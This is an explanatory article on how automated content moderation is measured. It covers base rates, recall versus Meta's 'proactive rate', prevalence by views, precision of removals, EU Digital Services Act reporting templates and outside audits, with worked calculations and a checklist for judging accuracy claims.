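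The 82% figures from De Smedt and colleagues are averages over the two classes. The error counts in their paper give a recall of 84% for jihadist tweets and a false positive rate of 19%. If one tweet in a thousand were jihadist, the detector would find about 840 of the 1,000 jihadist tweets in a million and wrongly flag about 193,000 others, for a precision of 0.43%. The researchers imagined moderators inspecting flagged tweets on a dashboard. At that precision, the moderators would read about 230 flagged tweets for each jihadist one.

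Most of the harmless tweets in this test came from reporters, imams and others writing about the same subjects as the jihadists, so the detector would probably wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary tweets. But it flagged 7% of *Alice in Wonderland*, and with a false positive rate of 7%, precision would still be only about 1%.

The same paper includes a test on long documents in which accuracy was misleading because the classes were uneven. The detector correctly classified about 86% of a mix of 50 jihadist manifestos and 450 Wikipedia articles. It flagged 40 of the manifestos and 60 of the articles, so its precision was 40%. Flagging nothing would have given 90% accuracy.

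### The proactive rate

Social media companies can publish figures from real traffic instead of artificial test sets. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports a "proactive rate" for each of its policies. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines this as the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before any user reported it. The rate for hate speech was 23.6% when Facebook first published it and over 97% by October 2021, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) by Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity. The rate for bullying and harassment rose from 16% to almost 49% during 2020, according to Facebook's *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection* (2021). Meta told the UK Parliament that the rate for fake accounts was 99.9% in the last quarter of 2025.

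The proactive rate is easy to mistake for recall, but it leaves out every violating post that the company never acted on.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission internal documents, some of which contained estimates closer to recall. One document said that Facebook was deleting less than 5% of the hate speech posted there and called this optimistic, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. Another said that the company acted on about 2%. *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane's essay on Facebook's part in the violence there, quotes more of the documents. Earlier and more rigorous estimates had been close to 3% for hate speech, and the figure for violence and incitement was about 0.6%. In Afghanistan, Facebook acted on 0.23% of hate speech.

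Kissane explains how a proactive rate of 95% fits with these estimates. A company that removes 5% of 2,000 hateful posts removes 100. If its systems found 95 of those before any user reported them, the proactive rate is 95%, but the systems caught only 4.75% of the hateful posts. Several news outlets had read the figure as recall, and one wrote in 2020 that Facebook was removing 95% of hate content before anyone saw it.

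The proactive rate can rise while detection gets worse. Suppose the systems in Kissane's example find only 60 posts the next year, and user reports lead to the removal of only one more because users have grown tired of reporting. The proactive rate rises to 98%, although the company removes 61 posts instead of 100. Tonneau and colleagues, citing a 2021 critique by Noah Giansiracusa, warn that platforms' transparency reports omit detailed performance measures or present them misleadingly.

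The leaked estimates also have problems, because they come from excerpts that a whistleblower's lawyers chose and their denominators vary. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes a 2021 study estimating that Facebook "may action as little as 3-5% of hate", while PhoneArena describes the same range as a share of hate speech views, which could be a very different quantity.

A rough calculation suggests the estimate is at least plausible for posts. Facebook took down 26.9 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2020. If that was 5% of the hate speech on the platform, people posted about 540 million pieces. Meta now counts hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter on Facebook and Instagram together. If that means between 200 and 500 billion, 540 million would be 0.1% to 0.3% of everything posted, about the rate researchers have measured on Twitter.

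In response to the leaks, Rosen said that removal is only one of Facebook's tools. The company also shows likely violations to fewer people, stops recommending groups that often post them, and sends uncertain cases to reviewers. He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He gave no other estimate of the share removed, but said that Facebook sets a high threshold for automatic removal to avoid deleting posts that describe or condemn hate. As a result, according to one of the leaked memos, a classifier set to delete at 95% precision was "never going to make much of a dent".

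### Prevalence by views

Rosen wanted the public to judge Facebook by the prevalence of hate speech, which he put at 0.05% of views, almost half the level of three quarters earlier. His figure is not comparable with the 0.29% of tweets that were hateful in the 2026 follow-up to HateDay, because it is a share of views and covers only what people saw after the company had removed or demoted some of the hate speech.

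Meta's *Prevalence* (updated in 2025) describes how staff estimate prevalence by sampling views and labelling the content in each as violating or not. For some policies, they sample more heavily where violations are more likely, such as in groups, to narrow the range of uncertainty. The page gives the example of a prevalence between 0.18% and 0.20%. A simple random sample would need about 730,000 labelled views to give a range that narrow.

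For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as the page's example that no more than 0.04% of views are of terrorist propaganda. If reviewers find no violations in n random views, the upper limit is about 3 / n, so 7,500 views without a violation would give a limit of 0.04%. Such a limit may depend more on the sample size than on the amount of terrorist propaganda, and labelling more views could lower it even if that amount stayed the same.

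The samples cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views but leave out private messages. Labelling mistakes can badly distort such low rates, so Meta sometimes has two people review a sample, with a third to settle disagreements.

Changes in labelling have shifted published prevalence figures. The reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to new reviewer training and procedures, and says that Meta will start using AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports. The next report, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), shows the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but a change in how Meta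 labels its samples could also have contributed.

Prevalence is the best of Meta's figures for judging how much abuse people see, but it does not measure recall, because it counts views of abuse that got through but not the views that removals prevented.

### Precision of removals

In December 2025 Meta began publishing the precision of its enforcement. Meta's *Precision* explains that staff sample the content Meta has acted on and check how much of it broke the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gave the first results, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the middle of 2026, the averages were about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram.

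Meta's precision figures come from real removals, so they don't need correcting for the base rate. However, they cover decisions by human reviewers as well as detectors, and the headline averages combine all of Meta's policies. If hateful conduct made up 1% of removals, a precision of 50% for that policy would lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced in the quarter. This figure is far lower than one removal in ten because it divides the same mistakes by all content instead of by removals. If people produced 200 billion pieces of content, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals.

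Counts of mistakes are hard to interpret without the number of removals. After loosening its rules in January 2025, Meta said it had halved its mistakes while prevalence was largely unchanged for most kinds of violation, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. But Meta was also removing less, and halving removals would halve mistakes without any improvement in precision.

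Meta's figures for its newest moderation systems are also relative. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company as saying that on average the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. The new systems would remove 990 correctly and 87 wrongly, which raises precision from 90% to 92%. If the reviewers had been finding 20% of violations, the systems would find 22%. Employees quoted in the article say the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English. An overall average could easily hide such a weakness.

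All these kinds of figure can be true at once. On a hypothetical platform, people publish 1,000,000 posts, 2,900 of them hateful. The platform removes 160 posts, 145 of them hateful, and its systems found 152 of the 160 before anyone reported them. The 1,000,000 posts get 10,000,000 views, 5,000 of them on hateful posts.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 997,230 of 1,000,000 posts | 99.7% |
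| Proactive rate | 152 of 160 removals | 95% |
| Precision of removals | 145 of 160 removals | 91% |
| Recall | 145 of 2,900 hateful posts | 5% |
| Prevalence by views | 5,000 of 10,000,000 views | 0.05% |
| Wrongful removals | 15 of 1,000,000 posts | 0.0015% |

Only the recall figure shows that the platform left 2,755 hateful posts online. Recall and accuracy are the only figures in the table that require an estimate of how many hateful posts nobody acted on, and those missed posts barely affect accuracy.

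### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", but does not define accuracy. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that the Act requires only "indicators", so anyone who interprets it as requiring more must justify that from the law's purpose.

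A 2024 EU regulation prescribes a template for platforms' transparency reports. It requires "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", as quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which calls the EU's transparency rules the most developed. Platforms must also describe the input criteria and the method used to produce the indicators. According to the European Commission, very large platforms report twice a year and must break accuracy down by official EU language, while other services report once a year. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* says companies had to start collecting data for the template on 1 July 2025, with the first harmonised reports due in early 2026.

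Recall "for automatically removed content" is an odd quantity because a post that the system missed is, by definition, not automatically removed. The platform therefore has to decide which missed posts to count. Suppose that the imaginary platform's systems automatically removed all 152 posts they found first, and that 138 of those posts were hateful.

| Hateful posts counted in the denominator | Recall of the automated system |
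|---|---|
| All those on the platform (2,900) | 4.8% |
| Those the platform removed by any means (145) | 95% |
| Those it removed automatically (138) | 100% |

The second version is nearly the same as the proactive rate. The platform's description of its method should make clear which version it used, and a reader should check this before comparing two companies.

The precision that companies report for each language also depends on how common abuse is in that language. In the 2026 follow-up to HateDay, hate was about five times as common in French tweets as in Portuguese ones. At those rates, a detector with the same error rates as the Wikipedia detector would have a precision of 53% in French and 17% in Portuguese. The gap would look like neglect of Portuguese, even though the detector's error rates were the same in both languages. Readers would need to know the share of content that breaks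 the rules to tell whether such a gap comes from neglect or from a difference in how common abuse is. Neither the Act's wording nor the template's list of indicators calls for that figure.

The first harmonised reports have not made platforms easy to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that YouTube reported its accuracy, precision and recall in two separate files, one for users' content and one for advertisements. It also compared the reports with the statements of reasons that platforms must give for individual moderation decisions. In those statements, TikTok's moderation was mostly fully automated and X's almost entirely manual, so a precision figure for automatic removals would describe most of TikTok's moderation but very little of X's. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of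 their decisions in the statements as fully automated, which makes it hard to know which decisions their error rates are meant to cover.

### Outside audits

An outside audit can avoid these problems if the auditor chooses the sample and publishes its make-up. But companies rarely make their internal detectors public, so researchers mostly test services that anyone can use, such as the Perspective API. In HateDay, which included Perspective, the highest F1 in any of the 12 random samples was 0.47, for India, far below the scores commercial services get on benchmarks.

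Auditors can also count abuse on the platform, but they depend on their own detector to do so. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published an analysis of nearly 8 million Facebook comments addressed to 100 members of the US House of Representatives. It compared the six months before Meta loosened its rules with the six months after. Abusive comments tripled and threats of violence quadrupled, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The researchers used two OpenAI language models to classify the comments and reported an accuracy of about 79%.

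The meaning of the 79% figure depends on how the hand-checked comments were chosen. If only flagged comments were checked, 79% is the precision, and about one in five flagged comments was harmless. If the comments were a random sample, 79% is the accuracy, and flagging nothing would have been more accurate if fewer than 21% of the comments were abusive.

Errors of this size would not necessarily undermine the finding. If the models made mistakes at the same rates in both periods, the flagged share would understate the increase in abuse. Suppose the models caught 80% of abusive comments and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and the flagged share rose from 2% to 6%. The true share would have risen fivefold, from 1.3% to 6.3%. But the flagged share could overstate the increase if political arguments became angrier without becoming abusive, because the models would then have flagged more harmless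 comments by mistake.

Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Both sides could be right, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, and abuse in them could triple without noticeably changing an average over all views. The watchdog's figure is more relevant to a member of Congress, and Meta's to a typical user.

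### Checking a claim

Suppose a company advertises that its detector is 95% accurate, and half of the test posts were abusive. The detector might find 90% of abusive posts and never flag a harmless one, or it might find every abusive post and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. Either would be 95% accurate on that test set. At a base rate of 0.29%, the first would have a precision of 100% and the second 3%.

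To narrow that range, a reader needs these facts:

- The recall and the false positive rate at the threshold in use, or the four counts of right and wrong decisions. The false positive rate needs at least two significant digits.
- The number of abusive posts and the number of harmless posts in the test.
- How the posts got into the test set, and whether the training data came from the same sources or authors.
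- The share of abuse in the stream where the detector will run, under the same definition that the test labels follow.
- For a platform's figure, what the company divided by: posts removed, posts found, all posts or all views. A figure that claims to measure recall should come with an account of how the company looked for the posts it missed.
- Whether the rules, the labellers or the measuring method changed between two figures that a company presents as a trend.
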